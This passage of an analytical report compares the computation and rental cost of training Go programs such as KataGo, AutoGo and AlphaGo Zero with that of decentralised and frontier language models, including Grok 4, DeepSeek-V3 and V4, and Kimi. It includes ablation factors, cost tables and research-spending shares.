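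After Covenant-72B, its developers left Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger model on the same part of the network. The model produced there in August 2026, Teutonic-I, was far smaller, with 8.6 billion parameters. Its training method was closer to Leela Zero's. Participants downloaded the best model so far and tried to improve it on their own. A new version replaced it only if it was clearly better at predicting text. In 70 days, the system compared 2,163 challengers with the current best model and adopted 203 of them.

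This almost removes the communication problem, but it wastes a lot of work because participants' improvements compete instead of adding up. The Teutonic model page gives an average score of 62.3 per cent on 11 tests, against 57.6 for Covenant-72B. It does not give the total computation or name the training data, so the result doesn't show that this method is more efficient. Participants may also have trained on material that resembled the test questions.

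### How far this is from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much computation as the largest models then, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still in training, falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those internet runs. Computation for internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

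Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long, mainly because decentralised projects would struggle to gather enough chips. By the token counts above, 20 of Covenant's participants together performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10²⁰ for one of the largest data centres, which is nearly 4,000 times as much. (It gives a figure for Covenant's network that is ten times higher, but that doesn't fit the batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report.)

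The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, over 700,000 volunteers gave it a peak speed of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 30 times that of Covenant's participants. A network could not have used all of that for training, because most of the computers had home internet connections and far too little memory. If it could have, it would have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4.

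Paying contributors might attract more hardware than relying on volunteers. Epoch AI values Bitcoin mining equipment at about $30 billion, enough to buy a data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much money a decentralised network can attract. Miners invested that money because they expected to earn it back, and a network that gives its models away would need another source of income to pay contributors.

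Large companies may use the same methods to connect their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this separately from training by a community over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run across a dozen sites that would use 10 gigawatts. Spreading a run this way gets around a shortage of electricity in any one place, but it doesn't help a group that wants to replicate a model and can't afford the chips.

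### Does reinforcement learning suit volunteers better?

A language model trained with reinforcement learning generates the data it learns from, as a Go program does in self-play. Different computers can generate answers to problems without communicating with each other, so this part of the work is as easy to divide as playing Go games.

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, tried this in 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which outside contributors' computers used the model to answer mathematics and programming problems, while a trusted group of machines updated the model and sent out new versions. Contributors could use a version a few steps old, so they didn't have to wait for each update. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part.

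The system also had to check the contributors' work, since someone could save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. Each contributor sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with the answer. A checker could run the finished text through the real model and compare the results with the fingerprint. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, because the model can process a complete text at once but has to write one token at a time. The system also chose the problems for each contributor, so nobody could pick only the easy ones.

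Reinforcement learning for language models suits volunteers' computers better than pretraining does, but much less well than Go does. INTELLECT-2's model takes up 64 GB, so downloading a new version at 100 megabits per second takes about 85 minutes, compared with four seconds for the Go network. Running the model also takes more memory than one gaming graphics card has, although contributors can combine several cards. The central machines also do a larger share of the computation. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took about four times as much computation as training, while in AlphaGo Zero, playing the games took nearly 400 times as much. A language-model project that doubles its volunteers therefore soon has to enlarge its central cluster as well.

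INTELLECT-2 also began with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. The volunteers did not train a model from scratch, so this was not a replication. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) reports only modest improvements over QwQ-32B on mathematics and programming tests. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, the company went back to training in a single cluster.

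## How KataGo cut the cost of self-play about fiftyfold

Hundreds of volunteers shared the work of self-play, but together they still had to supply an enormous amount of computation. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, looked for ways to reduce it. He began experimenting with Go networks in his spare time in 2018, and with the firm's help he trained KataGo, a program that learns from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. In June 2019, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, KataGo overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which had used 2,000.

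### What the 19-day run cost

KataGo started with random parameters and no human games. It ran on V100s, the same type of GPU that Facebook used for ELF OpenGo. For most of the run, 24 of them played games, two tested new networks against old ones, and one or two did the training. By the end, KataGo had played 4.2 million games and used 1.4 GPU-years, or about 12,300 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $25,000, compared with $1.3 million for ELF OpenGo.

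Wu then ran three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF's final model. KataGo won 239 games when both programs made 1,600 playouts per move, and 246 and 254 in the two matches where both had the same time per move. These scores put KataGo 69 to 96 Elo ahead, a small but clear lead given the margin of error of about 36. Like ELF's own results, the matches don't show that KataGo had reached the level of AlphaGo Zero's forty-day version.

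Like Leela Zero, KataGo began with a small network and moved to larger ones. Each larger network trained on the same games as the current one and replaced it once its predictions were equally accurate. The table shows KataGo's strength at the end of each stage. The GPU-days are estimated from the number of GPUs in use.

| Day | Network | Games so far | GPU-days so far | Rent at $2 per GPU-hour | Elo relative to ELF | Wu's description |
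|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 blocks, 96 channels | 0.4 million | 15 | $700 | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 1.75 | 10 blocks, 128 channels | 1.0 million | 35 | $1,700 | −850 | Strong professional |
| 7.5 | 15 blocks, 192 channels | 2.5 million | 190 | $9,000 | −329 | Superhuman |
| 19 | 20 blocks, 256 channels | 4.2 million | 510 | $25,000 | +76 | Superhuman |

A later team that only wants a superhuman program could therefore stop after about a third of the computation, since matching a particular rival program takes much more than surpassing the best humans.

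The $25,000 also leaves out Wu's other runs. He trained KataGo for a week in February 2019 on up to 35 GPUs, and later made ten runs of about two days each to test his techniques. If those ten used as many GPUs as the main run in its first two days, all the runs together took a little over twice the computation of the main run. That is close to the median multiple of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues estimated for language models.

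### How Wu measured the factor of 50

The simplest comparison is in GPU time. ELF's 74 GPU-years divided by KataGo's 1.4 gives 53, and because both programs used V100s, none of the saving came from better chips. Some of it could have come from better engineering, though, since a program that keeps its GPUs busy needs fewer hours for the same work. Wu therefore also compared the number of network evaluations in self-play, and weighted each one by the size of the network:

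cost of an evaluation ∝ blocks × channels²

The number of channels is squared because each channel in a layer is computed from every channel in the layer before. By this measure, KataGo's final network takes 24 times as much computation to evaluate as its first. Wu counted KataGo's evaluations directly. For ELF, he multiplied the number of moves by 1,600 playouts and subtracted 20 per cent, because a search sometimes reaches the same position by two sequences of moves and needs to evaluate it only once. He calls the measure crude, but it also gives a factor of about 50.

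Compared with Leela Zero, the reduction is only about tenfold. Wu considers this figure conservative for several reasons. Leela Zero's last networks had 40 blocks, and the test games gave both programs the same number of playouts, which favours the program with the larger network. Wu also left the compute for games played with Facebook's networks out of Leela Zero's total. And because Leela Zero's training took years, it was less affected by the delays that leave thousands of GPUs playing at once with an outdated network. However, software bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 per cent of Leela Zero's training, which exaggerates KataGo's early lead.

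Like KataGo, Leela Zero had saved compute by starting with small networks, which ELF did not do. The factor of 10 is therefore probably a better measure of what Wu's new techniques achieved.

### Six techniques and what each was worth

To measure a technique's effect, Wu trained KataGo without it for about two days and rated the result. He then calculated how many times as much computation this run had needed as the full version to reach the same rating, so a factor of 1.5 means 50% more computation.

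**Varying the search length (1.37).** However long a game is, it has only one result, so a network learns to forecast winners faster from many quick games with short searches. It learns to choose moves better from long searches, because a short search rarely departs from the network's own first choice and has little to teach it. AlphaZero used 800 playouts for every move, which was a compromise. KataGo instead makes a long search on a random quarter of its turns and a short one on the rest, and trains only on the positions with long searches. After the first two days, the long searches had 1,000 playouts and the short ones 200, for an average of:

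0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 200 = 400 playouts per turn

KataGo could therefore play two and a half times as many games in the same time as with 1,000 playouts on every turn. Wu also tried five fixed search lengths between 100 and 600 playouts, and all of them did worse.

**Forcing playouts and then removing them (1.25).** Self-play programs add random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search sometimes tries a move it would normally ignore. But a good move can look bad at its first evaluation, and then the search drops it straight away. KataGo therefore gives every move that the search has tried a minimum number of playouts:

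minimum = √(2 × P × N)

P is the move's probability after adding the noise, and N is the total number of playouts so far. A move with a probability of 1 per cent in a search of 1,000 playouts gets at least four or five of them.

Most of these moves really are bad, and in AlphaZero the playouts wasted on them become part of the probabilities that the network learns to imitate. Before training, KataGo subtracts the forced playouts that the search would not have chosen by itself, so it can explore as much as it needs to without learning to play the bad moves.

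**Looking at the whole board (1.60).** Each layer of a normal Go network calculates the values at a point from that point and its immediate neighbours, so information moves only one point per layer. But the best move can depend on stones far away. In a *ko*, for example, two players could keep capturing each other's stone for ever, so the rules forbid recapturing at once. The player who wants to recapture makes a threat elsewhere, and can recapture if the opponent answers it. The outcome therefore depends on threats all over the board. Wu added a step called global pooling to two or three of the network's blocks. It takes the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board and passes the results to every point.

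**Predicting the opponent's reply (1.30).** KataGo's network learns to predict both its own next move and the opponent's reply. KataGo never uses the predicted reply when it plays, but learning to predict it gives the network more to learn from each position with almost no extra computation. Researchers at Facebook had already found that this helped a program trained on human games.

**Predicting who owns each point, and the score (1.65).** If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, so a misjudged corner produces large errors at exactly those points. Training reduces this quantity along with the others:

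−(1.5 / b²) × Σ o · log ô

Here b is the width of the board, o is 1 if a player ends up owning a point and 0 if not, ô is the network's prediction, and the sum covers all points and both players. With this weighting, all the points together count about as much as the result of the game. The network also predicts the final score.

This only works if games continue to the end, so KataGo doesn't resign in self-play. Instead, it shortens its searches when one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns.

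**Go-specific inputs (1.55).** AlphaGo Zero's network received little more than the positions of the stones over the last few moves. KataGo's also receives facts that ordinary code computes from the rules, including which stones have only one, two or three free points next to them, which areas are completely safe, and which stones the opponent can capture in a *ladder*, a forced sequence that may run across the board. The factor also covers two small changes that end finished games sooner.

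| Technique left out | Elo lost | Factor | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the search length | 87 | 1.37 | General |
| Forced playouts and their removal | 53 | 1.25 | General |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 | General |
| Opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 | General |
| Ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 | Go-specific |
| Go-specific inputs | 161 | 1.55 | Go-specific |

The speedups from the general techniques multiply to 3.6, and those from the Go-specific ones to 2.6. The boundary isn't sharp, because Wu thinks one of the Go-specific techniques, predicting the parts of a result, should help wherever a result is made up of parts. None of the techniques gave KataGo information about which moves are good, so it still had to discover all of its strategy by playing.

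### Do the general techniques work in chess?

A recent chess project provides a partial test. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program from scratch in 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. It played 3.25 million games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero's chess program. With 100,000 playouts per move, it reached about 3,250 Elo against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess program that Braun limited to a fixed amount of search. Braun's program didn't play AlphaZero, so the result doesn't show that it is equally strong.

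Braun kept global pooling, forced playouts and their later removal, and a version of the extra move prediction, and also started with a small network. Varying the search length did not work. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are easier to predict, so there was less to gain from playing more of them. The short searches took 43 per cent of the search effort, but the program did not learn its move choices from them. Mixing short and long searches also left the GPUs partly idle, because the few games with long searches were still running after the others had finished.

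This suggests that "general" techniques depend on the game. The evidence for the techniques Braun kept is also weak, because the study measured the whole system's strength and did not test most of them separately.

### From nine to fifty

Together, Wu's six factors come to much less than 50:

1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 × 1.65 × 1.55 ≈ 9.1

Part of the difference comes from savings that all the test runs shared, so comparing the runs could not show their effect. Every run started with small networks. By Wu's measure of computation, producing all of the main run's training positions with the final network would have taken about 1.7 times as much. Every run also used much shorter searches than ELF, which used 1,600 playouts. The longest fixed length Wu tested was 600.

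The test runs also covered only about 7 per cent of the main run's self-play GPU time. Wu found that global pooling, forced playouts and the reply prediction made little difference at first but helped more later, so he thinks that 9.1 is too low. If each of the six factors were a third larger over the full run, their product would be 51.

The rest may be due more to ELF than to KataGo. Wu suggests that differences in infrastructure and implementation contributed, but he could not afford to repeat Facebook's run to check.

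The saving can also be divided into less compute per game and fewer games. KataGo used about 0.003 GPU-hours per game, and ELF used about 0.04, roughly 13 times as much. KataGo also needed only a quarter as many games as ELF, which had played about 17 million by the time of its final model. Searches a quarter as long and smaller early networks explain a factor of about seven in the compute per game. Much of the remaining factor of two probably comes from more efficient software and from smaller boards, on which KataGo played at least half of its games.

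Within days of DeepMind's paper, Pascutto had suggested small networks and searches of 400 playouts, the average KataGo later used. A large part of the reduction in compute therefore came from ideas that were available from the start. Wu made short searches work without harming what the network learned, and found ways for it to learn more from each game.

### What KataGo did with the saving

KataGo kept getting more efficient. In a Jane Street post announcing the February 2019 run, Wu estimated that it had reached professional strength with as little as a fifth of the computation Leela Zero needed. The 19-day run passed the February version after three and a half days, using about a third as much GPU time. According to KataGo's training history, a third run, started in December 2019, overtook the 19-day version in 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs. The project estimates that the third run was 1.5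 to 2 times as efficient as the 19-day run.

But the third run continued for 157 days of training, mostly on about 46 GPUs, and used roughly 6,700 GPU-days, or 13 times as much as the 19-day run. Its final networks were more than 700 Elo stronger. In the last 12 days, the best network gained about 230 Elo, mainly because the project reduced the size of each training step. A program's rating in the middle of a run can therefore be a poor guide to what the same computation could achieve.

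Volunteers took over KataGo's training in November 2020. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network at the time of its experiments had taken over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train. That is about 41 GPU-years, which is 29 times the compute of the 19-day run and more than half of what Facebook used for ELF. KataGo's 2019 level now took little compute to match, but its developers and volunteers had used the greater efficiency to build a much stronger program, which again took a lot of compute.

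KataGo's *About This Run* lists 1,520 contributors and 106 million games for the volunteers' run, more than three times as many games as AlphaGo Zero played in its forty-day run. In August 2026 the project began to switch to transformers, the type of network used in language models, in which each point on the board can use information directly from every other point. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks.

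### AutoGo and the price of catching up in 2026

Eric Jang's AutoGo seems to have reduced the cost further. Jang's preliminary figure is 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 12,000 for KataGo's 19-day run. In April 2026 his program won 80 of 104 games against a strong new KataGo network. He had a $10,000 grant of computing time and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he spent about $4,000 of it on exploratory research and $3,000 on the final run.

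However, the program that Jang put online did not learn to play from scratch. He said in the interview that he had trained it to beat KataGo's networks, although the AutoGo website describes it as "trained from self-play". At that time he was still checking whether his method also worked without those networks. The code on his project page for a version that learns only from self-play dates from 26 April, almost three weeks after the match. The 80 wins were therefore almost certainly by the program trained against KataGo.

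AutoGo is not a replication, because it relied on opponents that took others thousands of GPU-days to train. A language model trained on a leading model's text similarly relies on earlier work. Jang himself says being first always takes much more computation than catching up, because followers can learn from the finished system.

Jang also had faster hardware, recent Nvidia workstation cards instead of V100s, so the drop from 12,000 hours to 3,000 does not mean that his method is four times as efficient.

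The match result is also hard to interpret because Jang's project page doesn't give the number of playouts or time per move for either program. Winning 77 per cent of games corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo, and KataGo's developers estimate that doubling a program's speed is worth around 150 to 250 Elo. If AutoGo searched twice as much as its opponent, that alone could explain its lead.

A program that trains against one opponent may also learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses instead of playing well in general. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained a program to do this against KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, but it lost to amateurs. An earlier version needed only about 490 GPU-hours of training to beat KataGo almost every time when KataGo played without search. Nothing suggests that AutoGo wins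 this way, but games against other strong programs would be better evidence of its general strength.

Jang wanted to find out whether faster chips had made KataGo's techniques unnecessary. With KataGo as an opponent, he could leave out its extra predictions, and varying the search length made little difference. But he had not managed to build a strong program through scale alone. He still found it useful to begin on small boards, where a network quickly learns to judge finished positions.

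Until Jang confirms his results from scratch, KataGo's third run is a better guide to what replication costs. It passed the 19-day version after 8,000 to 9,400 V100-hours, which would cost $16,000 to $19,000 at $2 an hour.

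## What it costs to train a language model near the frontier

Renting GPUs for KataGo's 19-day run would cost about $25,000. Renting them to train the largest language model with a public estimate of its training compute would cost around $800 million. Some developers just behind the frontier have trained models for less than a hundredth of that, but the best-known figure, DeepSeek's $5.6 million, covers only the final training run.

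### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Cottier and colleagues estimated costs for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The most expensive was GPT-4, at $40 million in hardware value and energy, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The cost of training such models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and estimates based on cloud prices grew at almost the same rate. If that growth continued, the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027.

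On average, AI chips account for about 44 per cent of these costs, other server components for 29 per cent, the network between servers for 17 per cent, and electricity for 9 per cent.

Training compute has grown faster than cost because chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In its data, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4, and was still the largest known training run in 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 may have used at least twice as much as Grok 4, but their developers have not published figures that would confirm this.

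Grok 4's figure is an estimate too, and turning it into money requires two more assumptions. If xAI had rented H100s at $2 an hour and kept them at 35 per cent utilisation, the calculation would be:

5 × 10²⁶ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million GPU-hours

400 million × $2 = $800 million

The 35 per cent utilisation figure is probably the weakest assumption here. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which reached 21 per cent of their peak when running steadily and 18 per cent once slow restarts were included. At 21 per cent, the cost of training Grok 4 would rise to $1.3 billion. Newer chips don't necessarily reduce the cost. A B300 at 21 per cent does only about 1.4 times as much work per hour as an H100 at 35 per cent, so it would have to rent for less than $2.70 an hour to be the cheaper choice.

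Reinforcement learning could raise the cost further, because the model generates answers during it, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If half of Grok 4's computation had gone into reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the run would have taken 900 million GPU-hours and cost $1.8 billion.

Owning chips costs a company about half as much as renting them, so training Grok 4 on owned chips would cost $400 million. The trend line from Cottier and colleagues, extended from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4's release in July 2025, gives about $310 million. Training costs at the frontier have therefore risen roughly as Cottier and colleagues expected.

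Few companies could do such a run. It would take 84 days with 200,000 H100s, and the cluster would cost $6 billion at the $30,000 per chip used earlier. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, so it could finish the run in 24 days.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The training computation depends on the parameters in use, called active parameters, so the usual approximation becomes:

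6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. DeepSeek used H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the cost as follows.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
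| Extending the model to long documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPU-hours are a disclosure, while the $2 is DeepSeek's assumption about the market price and says nothing about what the company paid.

DeepSeek's reported pretraining hours are plausible, though some people doubted that so few could be enough. They imply a utilisation of about 35 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, which is good but not extraordinary. (DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so utilisation was lower relative to that higher peak.) *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a separate cost model and predicts a similar total of 2.5 million GPU-hours. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour. Anyone can count the parameters in the published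 weights, so the main figure that readers must take on trust is the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance to be comparable or worse. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The number of active parameters therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours. DeepSeek's achievement was to get as good a model with so few active parameters, and to train it efficiently on chips with slow connections.

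The $5.576 million excludes salaries and the purchase of the hardware, as well as the earlier research and experiments. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 GPUs in the cluster would cost about $61 million. The figure covers only the cost of renting chips for this run, assuming somebody already knows exactly what to run, so these omissions don't make it wrong.

### What other followers have spent

DeepSeek's next large model took about three times as much computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

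6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, pretraining would cost about $16 million. Across Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilisation and price, the cost could be between $12 million and $55 million. DeepSeek estimates that the model is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The smaller V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, would cost about $4 million to pretrain.

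These estimates are probably a little low even if the assumptions are right, because the factor of six ignores the computation that relates tokens to each other. That computation was only about 2 per cent of the total for Beam, but its share grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained V4 on passages of up to a million tokens.

In November 2025 several outlets reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, had cost $4.6 million to train. According to *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025), chief executive Yang Zhilin replied that this was not an official number, and that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments are a major part of it. The underlying K2 model has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The same method as for V4 gives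 a pretraining cost of $4.8 million. So $4.6 million is a plausible cost of renting the compute for K2's pretraining, but a poor guide to what the company spent.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it very near the frontier at release, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. Moonshot did not give the number of active parameters or training tokens when it announced the model, so a proper estimate is impossible. If K3 activates the same share of its parameters as V4-Pro and was trained on as many tokens, pretraining would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $27 million. Moonshot describes the design as sparser than K2's, meaning that a smaller share of the parameters is active, so the true figures could well be lower. Moonshot's president,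 Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply add more compute, according to a Fortune (2026) article on Chinese developers' limited access to chips.

The table adds two models for which *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists GPU-hours: gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Apertus, from Swiss public research institutions. It prices every GPU-hour at $2, although the chips differ.

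| Model | FLOP | GPU-hours | Rent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million | $62 million | Disclosed hours |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | $12 million | Disclosed hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | Disclosed hours |
| gpt-oss-120b | Not disclosed | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | Disclosed hours |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million | $4.8 million | Estimate from size and tokens |
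| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4.0 million | Estimate from size and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 million | $16 million | Estimate from size and tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $27 million | Guess; active parameters and tokens unknown |

The four estimates at the bottom cover only pretraining. Unlike the disclosed figures, they could also be wrong because nobody outside the companies knows how efficiently the chips ran or how often a run had to restart. DeepSeek reports that V4's training was unstable at times, whereas V3's never had to restart from an earlier version of the model.

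### The experiments before the final run

Yang's objection applies to every figure in that table. Denain and Wu tried to measure how much it matters by comparing what companies spend on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for the models those companies released.

| Company | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
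| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals in documents they had to publish before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is an estimate, as are all the costs of final runs. Denain and Wu mostly calculated the costs of final runs from published details of the models, using the same formula as above. They assumed that companies pay for a model about three months before releasing it.

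The other 77 to 90 per cent went on small-scale tests of new ideas, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says companies spend this way because a large run is so long and expensive that they want to be sure of the method first. Grok 4 may be an example of what happens when a company isn't sure. It used more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that xAI's methods were behind those of its rivals.

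The number of chips these companies have also makes the low shares more plausible. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and about half of its computation that year went to research and training. Half of that capacity could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 19 days, so a company that releases only a few large models a year has much of its capacity left for other research.

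A follower should be able to avoid much of this expense. A leader has to test many ideas because nobody knows which will work at scale. A follower can read the papers, hear rumours, study how the leader's model behaves, or train on its outputs. Even just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to look. If this saves a lot of experimentation, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do.

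Of the two followers, only MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on.

But MiniMax's share depends heavily on one uncertain number. Denain and Wu's estimate for Hailuo 02, a video model that makes up much of the numerator, runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 per cent, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low, because they could not also remove the research spending on Hailuo from the total. The shares also depend on the assumed three-month delay. Spending at these companies was rising, so if the real delay is longer, the released models should be compared with an earlier, smaller budget, and the true shares are higher.

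Using shares to test the argument has a deeper problem. If a follower learns from the leader how to cut spending on its experiments and its final run by the same factor, its share stays the same, even though it spends far less in total. MiniMax's entire research compute for the year cost less than 3 per cent of OpenAI's. Some of that gap must reflect weaker models and fewer projects, and some may reflect what MiniMax learned from others, but shares from three companies can't separate the two. A better test would compare everything a leader and a follower spent to reach the same level, but no company has published those figures.

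The multiples give a range for what the computation for a replication might cost. Cottier and colleagues' median of 2.2 would raise DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million to $12 million, MiniMax's multiple would raise it to $25 million, and OpenAI's to $58 million. For a run like Grok 4's, the same three multiples give $1.8 billion, $3.5 billion and $8.3 billion. The lower end makes more sense for someone repeating a published recipe, since the higher multiples come from companies' whole research budgets.

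### People, data and post-training

Staff are a large expense at every scale. OpenAI credited 25 people for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, while Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost over each model's whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so staff remained a similar part of the total. For a cheap run, staff can easily cost more than the computation. Cottier and colleagues use $330,000 a year as a typical American salary with shares and benefits. At that rate, a hypothetical team of 100 would cost $33 million a year, six times the rent for DeepSeek-V3. Chinese salaries are probably lower, but they would have to be much lower for the team to cost less than the run.

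Company accounts show the same thing less directly. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, about a third of what it spent on research compute. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in six months, about two-fifths of its spending on research compute. These figures cover all employees, including those who didn't work on training models. Press reports suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving customers.

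Hardly anyone publishes the cost of data, and Cottier and colleagues leave it out of their estimates. DeepSeek more than doubled its training text between V3 and V4, and it had to filter out machine-written web pages, collect long documents such as scientific papers, and add examples of models working as agents. Some developers also generate text with a model. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so producing a trillion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3 would add only about 2 per cent to the FLOP of its pretraining. But at 5 per cent utilisation, it would cost $0.8 million, or 15 per cent of the pretraining cost. A follower can avoid this cost by using a published collection of generated text.

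Post-training used to be a small part of the training budget. It cost $10,000 for DeepSeek-V3, not counting the cost of R1, the model that V3 partly learned from. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. MiniMax disclosed a similar figure for its M1 model, $530,000 for three weeks on 512 H800s.

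Test runs add to the compute used in post-training. For the first stage of Olmo 3's post-training, Ettinger and colleagues tried four settings at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. These runs took 37,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training. For V4, DeepSeek used a more elaborate method: it trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, agent work and other fields, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The $16 million estimate for V4-Pro includes none of this training.

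Together, these costs explain how companies' budgets can be so much larger than the cost of any final run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for answering customers' questions, and a follower that only wants to train a model can avoid that expense. But Anthropic's research and development cost $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World.

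### Go and language models on the same bill

The table at the end of this comparison gives the cost of renting hardware for the final training runs. For the Go programs, it assumes V100s at $2 an hour, running at the speeds that Facebook and Wu achieved. At Google's TPU prices, AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run came to $8.8 million instead of $4.5 million. KataGo's FLOP count is a rough estimate, made by dividing the compute for the 17 million games behind ELF OpenGo's final model (about 8 × 10²² FLOP at 211 moves per game) by the factor of 50 that Wu measured.

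GPT-3 was also trained on V100s, and its rental cost assumes 20 per cent utilisation. GPT-4's rental cost is double the $40 million figure for its hardware value and energy. The last row is for a hypothetical training run twice the size of Grok 4's.

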